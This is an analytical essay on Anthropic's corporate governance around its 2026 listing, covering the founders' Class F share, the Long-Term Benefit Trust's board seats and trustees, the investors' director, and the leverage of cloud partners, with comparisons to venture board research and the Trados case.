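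The other three may still be less co-opted than directors at an ordinary company. A chief executive can win a director's loyalty by helping her get the seat, and he can keep it if he influences whether she stays. Under a trust, he may help her get the seat but have no influence over whether she stays, since the trustees can keep a director he wants removed. Nobody seems to have tested whether gratitude alone has the effects that Coles, Daniel and Naveen found.

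### The Amodeis' positions

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, names Daniela Amodei as both president and chairperson of the board. A chair normally runs the meetings, has a large say in the agenda and, on some boards, has a casting vote. Daniela Amodei therefore leads the board's oversight of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is her brother and her superior at the company.

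Hastings, as lead independent director, partly offsets the influence of an insider chair. At most companies, the lead independent director runs the meetings that independent directors hold without management. An insider chair also can't necessarily stop the other directors from acting. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman without Greg Brockman, their chairman, present.

Daniela Amodei also sits on the nominating and corporate governance committee, so she can help choose people who will oversee her and her brother. Anthropic can seat her there because it is a controlled company and therefore exempt from the independence requirement for that committee. It attributes this status to the Trust's power to elect most of the board rather than to the founders' votes. Anthropic planned to use the exemption only for this committee, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing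 Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Financial Express reported from the amended prospectus that a majority of the board and all members of the audit and compensation committees are independent.

Her influence on the committee may be greatest over the seats that the Trust doesn't fill, because the Trust can elect anyone it likes to its own seats. Still, five trustees with other jobs might welcome a list of willing candidates.

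### How Founder LLC votes

The seven members of Founder LLC, which holds Anthropic's single Class F share, are the Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

Libnanews' *Antropico*, an account of the final prospectus, describes how the seven vote:

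1. Each member has one vote inside Founder LLC.
2. A majority normally decides how to cast the Class F share, so four members are enough. Some decisions need a larger majority.
3. The share then casts 50.1% of the votes in a general stockholder vote, all on the same side.
4. If the members can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally divide in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders.

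Four founders can therefore elect a director whom the other three founders and every public shareholder oppose. Dario Amodei can't do this alone, but he and his sister need only two of the other five founders to vote with them.

The number of votes the Class F share carries adjusts to keep Anthropic's founders at 50.1% of the vote, even if they sell shares or the company issues new ones. If Class A shareholders have 1,000 million votes, the Class F share carries about 1,004 million. If the company then issues another 500 million Class A shares, it carries about 1,506 million. Founders at many other companies hold shares with a fixed number of votes, such as ten each, and lose some control when they sell those shares or the company issues new ones. Anthropic's founders needed something like the Class F share to stay in control, because Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according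 to a source cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

Each founder can also vote their own Class A shares as they like. A report on the Russian site Astera, which relays figures from TechCrunch, put the founders' combined holding after the offering at about 22% of that class. If all seven voted together, they would have about 61% of the total vote, with 50.1% coming from the Class F share and the rest from their 22% of the remaining 49.9%. The report gives 51.1%, which is probably a misprint.

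The deadlock rule matters little while all seven take part, because a yes-or-no vote among seven people always produces a majority. But suppose one has left and the other six are split three to three over a merger. If Class A shareholders favor the merger 60 to 40, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40, and the merger wins. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (The Legal 500, 2026) praises this arrangement, which hands a disputed decision to the other shareholders, although the founders' own Class A shares would still count.

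The seven have equal votes, but they are not fully independent of one another. In 2025 McCandlish was chief architect and reported to Daniela Amodei, yet he has a vote on whether she stays on the board. Members can also lose their place in Founder LLC if they quit, sell too many of their shares or do something that counts as "cause" for removal, according to The Straits Times. All seven left OpenAI before starting Anthropic, but a founder who now left Anthropic in protest at its safety decisions would apparently give up any say over the Class F share.

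### Which seats the founders control

Under the September 2026 draft of the prospectus, Class F and Class A shareholders would together elect three directors when the company listed. The draft named two of the three, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei. The Trust would elect the other four. The founders' 50.1% would therefore let them choose three of the seven directors.

Anthropic's four trust-appointed directors form a majority of the board, so together they could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. Only stockholders can remove him as a director. Four founders could keep him on the board, where he would help oversee his successor. In 2023, OpenAI's board had both powers, and it removed Sam Altman as chief executive and director at the same time.

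The founder share, Class F, was added after the first confidential draft of the registration statement, according to The Legal 500. The Trust already had the right to elect most of the board, but without Class F, ordinary shareholders would have had the deciding votes on the remaining seats and on general matters such as mergers. Class F therefore did more to secure the founders' own seats and to block a takeover than to keep investors from choosing a majority of the board.

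### When the founders' votes lapse

The Class F share has no expiry date. Under the October filing, it begins to lapse if Founder LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days. After a 450-day transition period, Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. The whole process takes 540 days. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

Libnanews reports that the trigger in the final prospectus is three founders, rather than fewer than three. This may be a translation error, since the article reads like a machine translation and the September draft also set the threshold at fewer than three. If three is correct, the process would begin after four of the seven founders had left, instead of five. The September draft also counted founders' successors, so the share could remain in place after most of the original founders had left.

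As founders leave, those who remain gain power. With three members left, any two could decide how to cast 50.1% of the votes. If the two Amodeis were among the three, they could elect themselves without anyone else's agreement. Control would then be much more concentrated than under the seven-person arrangement at the listing.

Once Class F is gone, Class A shareholders will decide general matters and elect directors to fill the board seats that don't belong to the Trust. The Trust will keep its seats if its Class T share is still in force. The board will also be split into three groups of similar size. Directors will serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year.

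A staggered board slows a hostile takeover. At an ordinary company with nine directors, a buyer can win only three seats at the first annual election and has to wait a year for a majority. By default, Delaware law also lets stockholders remove directors on such a board early only for cause. At Anthropic, a buyer couldn't win a majority through elections while the Trust filled most of the seats. Staggering would matter far more if Class T had lapsed too. Large American companies have mostly moved to annual elections this century, as KSL's report notes, because these make directors answer to shareholders more often.

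### Protection from the market, or from correction

Anthropic defends founder control by arguing that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and that the structure protects them from market pressure. The Straits Times' account of the September draft gives examples of the restraint the company has in mind. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities. It also chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety.

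Anthropic made both choices without a founder share. The choices are evidence that its leaders will sometimes give up revenue, but not that those leaders need 50.1% of the votes to do so. The company could reply that it was private at the time. A listed company's share price can fall within minutes of bad news, and funds can buy its stock to demand changes, so the same restraint would probably be harder after a listing.

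But shareholders' votes are only one source of commercial pressure. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power exceed $600 billion, according to International Business Times, and include contracts it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, so it would still owe that money if the founders delayed a model. thezvi also reads the company as expecting to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Founder control relieves neither pressure, and the founders may themselves believe they have to move fast.

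The seven founders also have a great deal of money at stake. The amended prospectus listed between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each, including some options and stock awards. At $74 a share, the middle of the price range before the offering, each holding would be worth about $18 billion. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave each with around $3.6 billion. They may therefore care as much as investors about the share price, although outsiders often assume they care less.

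The objection to founder control is that it also protects founders from people who are right. The Straits Times cites Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes. For years the company resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. The example is relevant to AI labs because these shareholders were asking for more caution, so insulation from investors doesn't always favor safety. The newspaper's other example, the effect of Elon Musk's social media posts on Tesla's share price, is weaker, since a volatile share price is little evidence of whether shareholders could have corrected him.

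Anthropic acknowledged much of the objection in its prospectus. It warned that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the structure could make it harder to remove directors or complete an unwanted merger, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The Legal 500's lawyer sees this disclosure as part of a fair bargain, because investors know the terms before they buy and can pay less for the shares. He contrasts Anthropic with Cloudflare, an internet company whose founders are being sued for trying to add such control seven years after it went public. But the bargain covers only people who buy the stock, not members of the public whom a model might harm.

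Shareholders who can't outvote the founders of a listed public benefit corporation can still sue. Under Delaware law, they may claim that the company has neglected its public purpose if they own 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* At $74 a share, $2 million is about 27,000 shares, and investors can combine their holdings to reach it. Winning would be harder, because directors are safe from liability if they made an informed, disinterested decision that weighed all three of the interests they must balance. Courts have decided very few such cases.

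## Investor representatives on the board

Investors in a private company can bargain for a seat on its board before they invest. They can't easily sell their shares if things go wrong, and no contract could cover everything the managers might do with their money. A director sees the company's internal figures, votes on its budget and can push for a new chief executive.

### How preferred shareholders elect a director

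The charter creates the investor's board seat, and a separate contract among the shareholders usually determines who fills it. The model voting agreement from NVCA (2025), the American venture capital industry's trade association, is written for a charter under which the preferred shareholders elect one director "exclusively and as a separate class". In such agreements, the shareholders typically promise to vote for the candidate chosen by a named investor, often the fund that led the round.

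If three funds hold 45%, 35% and 20% of the preferred shares, any two of them together can choose the director. But if the contract gives the fund with 35% the right to appoint the director, she depends on that fund alone for her seat, because it can replace her whenever it likes.

One vote out of five or seven rarely decides anything, so investors often ask for approval rights as well. They put these in the charter or in an investors' rights agreement, for which NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) is a standard form. Typically the company needs the consent of the director elected by the preferred stockholders to borrow above a set amount, hire or dismiss executives, enter a new line of business, or sell important technology. She can then block a decision that every other director supports, though she can't make one alone. This can even protect management, since she can keep a chief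 executive in office when the other six directors want to dismiss him.

### Two loyalties

*In re Trados* (2013), a ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery, is the best-known case on fund partners as directors. Trados made translation software and was backed by several venture funds. In 2005 the British company SDL bought it for $60 million. The preferred shareholders had a claim on the first $57.9 million, but executives were first paid $7.8 million under a bonus plan that the board had adopted to encourage them to pursue a sale. The preferred shareholders got the remaining $52.2 million and the common shareholders got nothing. Without the bonuses, the common shareholders would have received $2.1 million.

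A holder of common shares sued, and the judge, Travis Laster, found that six of the seven directors had a conflict of interest. Three worked for funds that held preferred shares. Two were executives who received bonuses from the sale. The sixth, supposedly an outsider, had business ties to Sequoia, one of the funds.

Laster reasoned that the three fund representatives owed duties to their funds as well as to Trados, and that Delaware law does not relax one duty because a director also owes another. He also noted that venture funds get most of their returns from a few very successful investments and that their partners have limited time. A company that is surviving but growing slowly takes up a partner's time with little prospect of a large gain, so the fund may want to sell it even when the common shareholders would do better to wait.

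Some invented numbers show why. A company's preferred shareholders have a claim on the first $60 million, and a buyer offers exactly that. If the board waits, the company is equally likely to be worth $100 million or $30 million, which is $65 million on average. The preferred shareholders get $60 million by selling now but an average of only $45 million by waiting. The common shareholders get nothing now and an average of $20 million by waiting. A director who wants the most valuable company should wait, while one who wants the most for her fund should sell. (The example assumes that the preferred shareholders wouldn't gain by converting their shares into common ones.)

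Because most of the board had a conflict of interest, the directors had to prove that the sale was fair. Laster criticized their decision process because they had barely considered the common shareholders as a separate group. But he found that Trados had no realistic prospect of growing fast enough to leave anything for the common shares after the preferred shareholders' claim. The common shares therefore had no value before the sale, so it was fair for their holders to receive nothing, and the directors won.

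The conflict between preferred and common shareholders weakens once a company is worth far more than its investors put in. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, according to the registration statement that thezvi quotes, and Nolan (2026) put its valuation that month at $965 billion. At that valuation, preferred shareholders gain more by sharing in the company's growth than by claiming their money back first, so they want much the same thing as common shareholders.

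The fund economics that Laster described could then have the opposite effect. A fund that needs a few enormous successes may favor a risky release, because it can lose no more than its stake and doesn't pay for most of the harm to the public. *Trados* offers no remedy, since the common shareholders would also profit from the risk.

### Investors who confront management

An investor representative is often the director with the least to fear from the chief executive. Her fund pays her, she usually has other companies to oversee, and management can't remove her from a seat that only investors fill. She also has a strong financial reason to act if the chief executive runs the company badly.

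Josh Lerner studied private biotechnology companies in *Venture Capitalists and the Oversight of Private Firms* (1995). Between two rounds of funding, the companies added an average of 1.75 venture capitalists to the board if the chief executive changed in that period, and 0.24 otherwise. Investors therefore seem to join boards when a company most needs oversight. The figures don't show whether the investors forced the chief executives out or arrived to help afterwards.

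Uber is a clearer case of confrontation. In June 2017 five of its large investors, led by the venture firm Benchmark, demanded that the founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resign. Benchmark had a partner on the board. Kalanick resigned, although he held shares with extra votes and the investors could not easily have outvoted him.

Venture funds compete to invest in promising companies, and a founder may avoid a fund known for removing founders. A partner who sits on a company's board and doubts its chief executive may therefore keep quiet to protect her fund's chances of making future investments.

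At OpenAI in 2023, outside investors defended the chief executive against the board. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that when Sam Altman's dismissal threatened a valuation of more than $80 billion, Microsoft and several venture capitalists joined the staff in pressing for his return. At Uber, investors had thought the chief executive was the threat to their money. An investor representative's independence from management is therefore most useful when the chief executive is both behaving badly and losing money, and much less useful when he is making money in a way that endangers other people.

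### How control moves as start-ups raise money

Michael Ewens and Nadya Malenko studied how the balance between founders and investors changes in *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (2020). They classified the directors of thousands of venture-backed American start-ups as executives, venture investors or independent directors, which let them compare who held a majority after each funding round.

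After the first financing round, executives typically controlled the board. After the second, the typical board had gained an independent director, who could decide disputes between executives and investors because neither group had a majority. In later rounds, investors usually gained a majority. Ewens and Malenko concluded that independent directors mediate between executives and investors in the middle period and mainly give advice later, when their votes no longer decide disputes.

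*The Role of Independent Directors in Startup Firms* (Brian Broughman, 2010) explains why founders and investors might both accept such a tie-breaker. Founders who control a board can refuse a sale that would pay the investors first, and investors who control it can force a sale that leaves the common shareholders with nothing. If a third person has the deciding vote, each side has to offer something she would prefer to the other side's proposal, so extreme proposals are less likely to succeed. This works only if she is neutral, so the sixth Trados director, who had ties to Sequoia, would have been a poor choice.

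At Anthropic, by contrast, investors voting as a class still chose only one of seven directors after all the company's funding rounds, and the Trust gained a majority. Investors may have accepted this because demand for the shares was so high, though the largest corporate investors also had their own reasons not to seek votes.

### Anthropic's investor seat

Anthropic created a board seat for investors in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round and issued the Trust's special shares. It said that the investors in that round and later ones would elect the new director, so that the board would hear their views directly.

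Yasmin Razavi, a general partner at the venture firm Spark Capital, took the seat. She had led Spark's investment in the round, which raised $450 million in May 2023, according to HotNews.ro's *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi*, a Romanian profile based on reporting by the Financial Times and Forbes. Spark invested $75 million, which she described as the largest sum it had ever put into a company. Spark's stake was worth about $11 billion by the time of the listing.

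The prospectus's table of shareholdings lists no shares for Razavi. She is a managing member of the entities that run several of Spark's funds, but she disclaims ownership of their Anthropic shares, as Financial Express reported. A reader relying on the table alone would conclude that she has less at stake than Reed Hastings, who has 9,410 shares. If Spark's partners take the customary fifth of the profits, they could share about $2.2 billion, though Razavi's portion isn't public.

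Successive versions of Anthropic's charter gave the investors' director different powers. In earlier versions, as loops describes them, certain decisions listed in a confidential agreement needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the investors' director. On a full board of seven, 61% means five directors. If these decisions also needed an ordinary majority, her objection raised the number of votes required from four to five. If she objected, the four trust-appointed directors would have needed the support of at least one of the Amodeis.

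The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 no longer had this rule. The investors' director kept a say over certain new shares, such as those for an employee option plan. The board could issue them by a simple majority, but without that director's approval, a clause protecting preferred shareholders from dilution would take effect.

Such clauses give investors more common shares when they convert their preferred ones. Under the usual formula, if a company with 10 million shares issues 2 million more at half the price the investors paid, each preferred share converts into about 1.09 common shares instead of one. Razavi could therefore make an option plan more costly for the other shareholders, but she could not stop it.

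In early October 2026, loops guessed that the investors' rights agreement gave her further powers, but Anthropic had not published it. On 26 October the company filed an investors' rights agreement as one of the 33 exhibits to its registration statement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). That version may not show which decisions the confidential list once covered, because the charter had already changed. Approval rights like these also normally end when a company lists, and Anthropic listed 24 days after the filing.

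### What the listing changed

Preferred shares usually convert into common shares when a company goes public, and after Anthropic's listing, all five of its share classes were common stock. The investors' separate vote appears to have ended with the conversion. Razavi stayed on the board as its only outside investor, according to HotNews.ro.

She and the Amodeis probably hold the three seats that the Trust doesn't fill. If so, the founders now decide who holds her seat, because they have a majority of the general vote.

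Razavi is still a partner at the same fund, but if this is right, her relationship to management has changed considerably now that four of the seven founders can replace her by voting together in Founder LLC. The investors who once elected her can't keep her on the board if the founders want someone else. Strictly speaking, she is no longer an investor representative, because she needs the founders' support to be re-elected.

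Razavi may still be quite willing to oppose the founders, because Spark pays her and losing the board seat would not reduce the value of Spark's shares. But venture funds often sell their shares or pass them to their own investors in the years after a listing, and their partners then tend to leave the board. If Razavi left, the founders could choose a successor with no similar position outside the company.

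### Influence without a seat

An investor can follow a board's work without joining it by appointing an observer, who attends meetings and usually receives the same papers as directors but has no vote and generally owes the shareholders no fiduciary duties. Microsoft gained an observer seat at OpenAI in November 2023, after the board had dismissed Altman with almost no warning to Microsoft. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership, and said it no longer needed the role because the new board had made enough progress.

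A board observer can learn the directors' concerns and speak before they vote. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a federal appeals court held that two observers could not be held liable as directors for a misleading share offering, partly because they could not vote and shareholders could not remove them. An investor with an observer therefore gets much of the information a director would have while taking on few of the obligations.

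The New York Times reported in March 2025, based on court filings, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes, board seat or board observer. Google and Amazon now hold non-voting Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as voting Class A shares. Class N shares generally become Class A shares if their holder sells them to an unrelated buyer.

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, a Russian report that relays TechCrunch. (Rijo mentions a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, which is hard to reconcile with the 14.7% unless the cap covers only some of its holdings.) The two companies gave up little influence by giving up their votes, because even if every share carried a vote, they would have only about 14% of the general vote between them. The founders' share gets 50.1% before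 the rest is divided.

Both companies have more influence as suppliers and financiers. The table combines the stakes in Sostav's report with Nolan's figures for earlier investments and the cloud contracts that thezvi quotes from The Wall Street Journal. Details of later financing come from Rijo and Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

| Partner | Investment | Contracts with Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
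| Amazon | 14.7% of the shares | $110 billion of cloud computing |
| Google | 13.7% of the shares | $111 billion of cloud computing; up to $10 billion more in financing |
| Microsoft | $5 billion committed in 2025 | $31 billion of cloud computing |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion of stock bought at the listing | Up to $42 billion in notes to cover chip rent |

Under the Broadcom agreement, Anthropic can pay rent on chips with notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period, and the interest adds to the debt each quarter.

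Conditions on funding can affect a safety decision more directly. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, of which $30 billion depended on milestones. Rijo reports that Google can tie this money to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract. If a payment depends on reaching a target by a certain date, holding back a model for six months of tests may lose the company that payment as well as the sales. The board can take this into account even if none of its directors represents Google.

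The listing greatly weakened this pressure. Because Google bought about $10 billion of stock, Anthropic could request only another $10 billion in financing from it, down from $20 billion, as Zinner explains. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. The remaining Google money is about 4% of those two amounts combined, so the board could afford to lose it.

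Computing power is harder to replace. A lab can't quickly move its work to another supplier's chips, and a cloud company that declines to expand a contract can slow the next model whatever the board decides. In a January 2025 report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, Federal Trade Commission staff found that the cloud companies had gained some consultation and control rights through their investments, and that developers had to spend much of the money on those companies' services.

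In November 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic through their partnership. Google's later commitments were much larger, but Anthropic also buys from Amazon, Microsoft and others, and Google would reduce the value of its own stake if it cut off Anthropic's supply.

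## Directors appointed by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, while Amazon and Google, which together own more than a quarter of the company, elect none. The Trust has no economic interest in Anthropic, and the company set up the board this way so that most directors would answer to people who gain nothing when the share price rises. How well this works depends on who chooses the trustees, who keeps them informed, and whether others can overrule them.

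### A trust with a purpose instead of beneficiaries

Anthropic set up the Trust as a purpose trust under the common law of Delaware. A purpose trust serves a goal, whereas an ordinary trust holds property for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustee misuses it. The Trust has the same purpose as the company. Its trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances stockholders' returns, the interests of the people it affects and its public benefit purpose, so they can't lawfully pursue safety while ignoring stockholders' returns.

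The Trust holds a single share of Class T stock, which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. The trustees therefore fill those seats much as preferred shareholders do. The five trustees cast the share's vote as a unit and can't sell it, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Public benefit corporations already existed, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* identifies the addition of the Trust as Anthropic's main innovation.

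Class T also entitles the trustees to notice of certain actions that could significantly change Anthropic or its business. Notice is weaker than a veto. If Anthropic had to notify the trustees of a planned merger, for example, they could replace directors who supported it, but only if the notice came early enough for them to find other candidates.

### How the Trust gained its seats

Anthropic planned to give the Trust control of board seats gradually, as the company passed certain dates and fundraising targets. The Trust would elect a majority of the board by 2027 at the latest. Anthropic wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested structure, and thought that a young company often works best with few people to consult.

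The handover of board seats to the Trust went faster than the deadline required. In December 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the Trust elected one of five directors and would eventually elect three. Under the 2024 timetable quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the Trust was to gain a second seat in July and a third in November.

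The trustees were slow to use these rights. The table assumes that they chose Chris Liddell, which is uncertain.

| Trust seat | Available | Filled | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | By December 2023 | May 2024, by Jay Kreps | At least five months |
| Second | July 2024 | May 2025, by Reed Hastings | Ten months |
| Third | November 2024 | February 2026, by Chris Liddell | 15 months |
| Fourth | By April 2026, when the board had seven members | April 2026, by Vas Narasimhan | Unknown |

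Kreps was the chief executive of Confluent, a data software company. Liddell had worked in Donald Trump's White House. An earlier director, Luke Muehlhauser, worked at the charitable grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The whole board's membership changed as follows.

| Date | Change | Directors afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2023 | Yasmin Razavi had joined as the investors' director | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Razavi, Muehlhauser |
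| May 2024 | Kreps joined; Muehlhauser had left | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Razavi, Kreps |
| May 2025 | Hastings joined | The same four and Hastings |
| 13 February 2026 | Liddell joined | The same five and Liddell |
| 14 April 2026 | Narasimhan joined | The same six and Narasimhan |
| 22 May 2026 | Kreps left | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Razavi, Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic listed on Nasdaq | The same six, as far as is known |

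Accounts of the listing mention these six people and no seventh director, so the seat that Kreps left was probably still empty.

### The majority announced in April 2026

When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. The board had seven members, so a majority meant at least four. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan were three of them. Anthropic had credited the Trust with choosing each of them when it announced their appointments, but it had not credited the Trust when it announced Liddell's in February.

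Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, at first took the April claim to mean that the Trust had also chosen Liddell. He later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, a possibility raised by Zach Stein-Perlman, a longtime critic of the Trust.

From November 2024, the Trust had the right to fill three seats on the old five-seat board. A participant in the online debate expected the other two to belong to the chief executive and the investors' director. After Hastings joined in May 2025, the five directors were Kreps, Hastings, Razavi, and Dario and Daniela Amodei. If that participant was right, Daniela Amodei held the third Trust seat, either because the trustees had elected her or because they had not replaced her.

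Later evidence favors Liddell. Loops counted both Amodeis in seats outside the Trust's control by October 2026, which left Liddell in one of the Trust's seats. However, Anthropic amended its charter that September and may have rearranged the seats. Liddell therefore probably held a Trust seat by the time of the listing, but it is still unclear who made up the fourth vote in April.

The announcement could be accurate whether the fourth Trust appointee was Liddell or Daniela Amodei. Outsiders chosen by the Trust could have outvoted the rest of the board if it was Liddell, but would have needed Daniela Amodei's vote if it was her. She is the chief executive's sister and also worked for him.

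The Trust appointees' majority lasted 38 days. After Kreps left on 22 May, they held three of the six occupied seats on either count. Kingston noticed that Anthropic still linked to a description of the Trust that referred to its majority in the future tense.

### Three seats or four?

Reports of the listing disagree about how many of the seven directors the Trust elects. Anthropic states on the cover of its registration statement that the "Class T directors" will be a majority of the authorized board, or at least four. Head Topics reports that the Trust elects three directors, other shareholders elect three, and the Trust only nominates the seventh. The board's nominating committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that director.

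These accounts are compatible if the seventh director is also a Class T director. Anthropic writes that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove Class T directors, which allows for an exception. thezvi also found, from reading the registration statement, that one Class T seat works differently from the others. Most likely, then, four seats belong to the Trust, but it can fill only three of them without anyone else's permission. The terms of the committee's veto are less certain, because Head Topics used AI to help compile its article from a CTV News story.

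Head Topics expects the founders to control the nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on it. If the founders do control it, they can't choose the seventh director themselves, but they can reject candidates until the trustees propose someone they like. They could also leave the seat empty, so that the Trust's appointees would make up only half of the remaining six directors. If Kreps's old seat is the shared one, the committee already has a say in who succeeds him.

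The seventh director would be unusually hard to remove, because the trustees would need the committee's consent and the committee apparently couldn't remove her by itself. She might therefore be freer than any other director to oppose both the trustees and the committee, but candidates known for doing so would find it hardest to get the seat.

### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND; Kanika Bahl, who ran the anti-poverty charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, which studied AI safety; and Zach Robinson, the interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US.

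Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. By late October 2026, Shah, the chair, was the only one of the original five still serving. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October.

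One seat on the Trust was empty after Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

Trustees choose their successors, so Dario Amodei has no vote on whether a trustee who opposes him stays. This protects the Trust from management, but it can't fully remove the company's early influence, because Anthropic chose the first trustees and their choices shaped the Trust's later membership.

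Management may also still suggest candidates. Kahn writes that Anthropic had "named" Stubbs to the Trust, although under the published rules the trustees elect new members. This may be loose wording, or the company may have helped find him. Daniela Amodei publicly praised Stubbs, which suggests that she welcomed the choice but is not evidence that she made it.

The trustees' independence from one another matters too, especially when there are few of them. Between August and October 2026 there were only three, so if a simple majority decided, two people could elect or remove most of Anthropic's directors. A third who disagreed would need at least one of their votes within a year to remain a trustee.

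### What "financially disinterested" covers

Anthropic calls the trustees financially disinterested because the Trust is meant to keep them from having any financial interest in the company. Class T stock pays no dividends and gives the trustees nothing if someone buys Anthropic. A trustee who votes to replace a director after a safety dispute should therefore lose no money if the share price falls.

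The filing, as quoted by Head Topics, describes this protection more cautiously, as an effort to "minimize exposure to financial performance". Some exposure may be hard to avoid now that Anthropic is a large listed company, because a trustee whose pension is in an ordinary index fund could indirectly own a little of its stock.

A more serious problem is that a trustee may want a job at Anthropic. Cuéllar went directly from overseeing the company's governance to joining its management. There is no evidence that he treated Anthropic leniently as a trustee, but a trustee who is considering such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the executives who could offer it. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for two or three years after they leave the trust would reduce this problem.

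Charitable giving is another possible source of influence. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, which Kahn says will give money to philanthropic organizations. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation The Standard reported before the listing.

A trustee who runs a charity might hope for a grant from the fund, or from the money the founders have pledged to give away, even without owning any shares. This is a possibility for Shah, who runs a global health charity. The Trust could deal with it by requiring trustees to disclose any grants their employers receive and to step aside from related decisions.

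### Directors' pay, information and removal

The trustees must be financially disinterested, but the directors they elect need not be. Hastings's 9,410 stock units were worth about $700,000 at $74 a share. Financial Express also reports a proposed $3 million share purchase by Liddell. If the board held back a model and the share price fell 10% as a result, Hastings would lose about $70,000 on those units, and Liddell would lose $300,000 on a purchase of that size.

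Neither loss would probably worry a rich man much. But when Anthropic explained in 2023 why it needed the Trust, it cited pay in shares as one of the pressures on directors. It then paid at least one Trust-appointed director in shares. Fixed cash pay would have given the directors, who make the decisions, the same insulation as the trustees.

In Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), Shah explains the trustees' choice of Hastings by citing his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society. Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity. He had also served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft.

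Hastings said he was joining because he believed in Anthropic's approach to developing AI. Most directors believe in the companies they join, but a director who trusts the company's approach may be slow to conclude that management has departed from it.

Both trustees and directors get most of their information from Anthropic. The company reportedly consults the trustees before it changes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it applies to more capable models. It also reportedly gives them its assessments of a model's abilities and safeguards before it releases the model. The trustees can use these assessments to ask the directors specific questions, but the people who write the assessments work for the company that wants to release the model.

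Some online commenters have proposed that the Trust hire its own staff. One suggested a technical adviser who owned no Anthropic shares and whom the company could not dismiss. Such an adviser could tell the trustees when a report left out an important test, which trustees with other full-time jobs might miss.

The trustees' right to remove directors gives them more control over directors than advice would. Dario Amodei can't remove Hastings for voting against him, but the trustees apparently can if they think Hastings defers too much to management. This makes Trust-appointed directors more independent of the chief executive but less independent of the Trust. The trustees' publicly known actions have all been appointments, so there is no known example that shows how willing they are to remove a director.

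### From the Trust's choice to the board's vote

Trustees can't instruct directors how to vote. Libnanews reports that, under the final prospectus, the Trust appoints directors and gives advice, while the board sets strategy. Kahn also describes the trustees as advisers to Anthropic's leadership on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks.

An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the Trust could not remove the chief executive, even once it had appointed three of the five directors. That is correct but may be too reassuring, because the trustees could elect directors willing to remove the chief executive.

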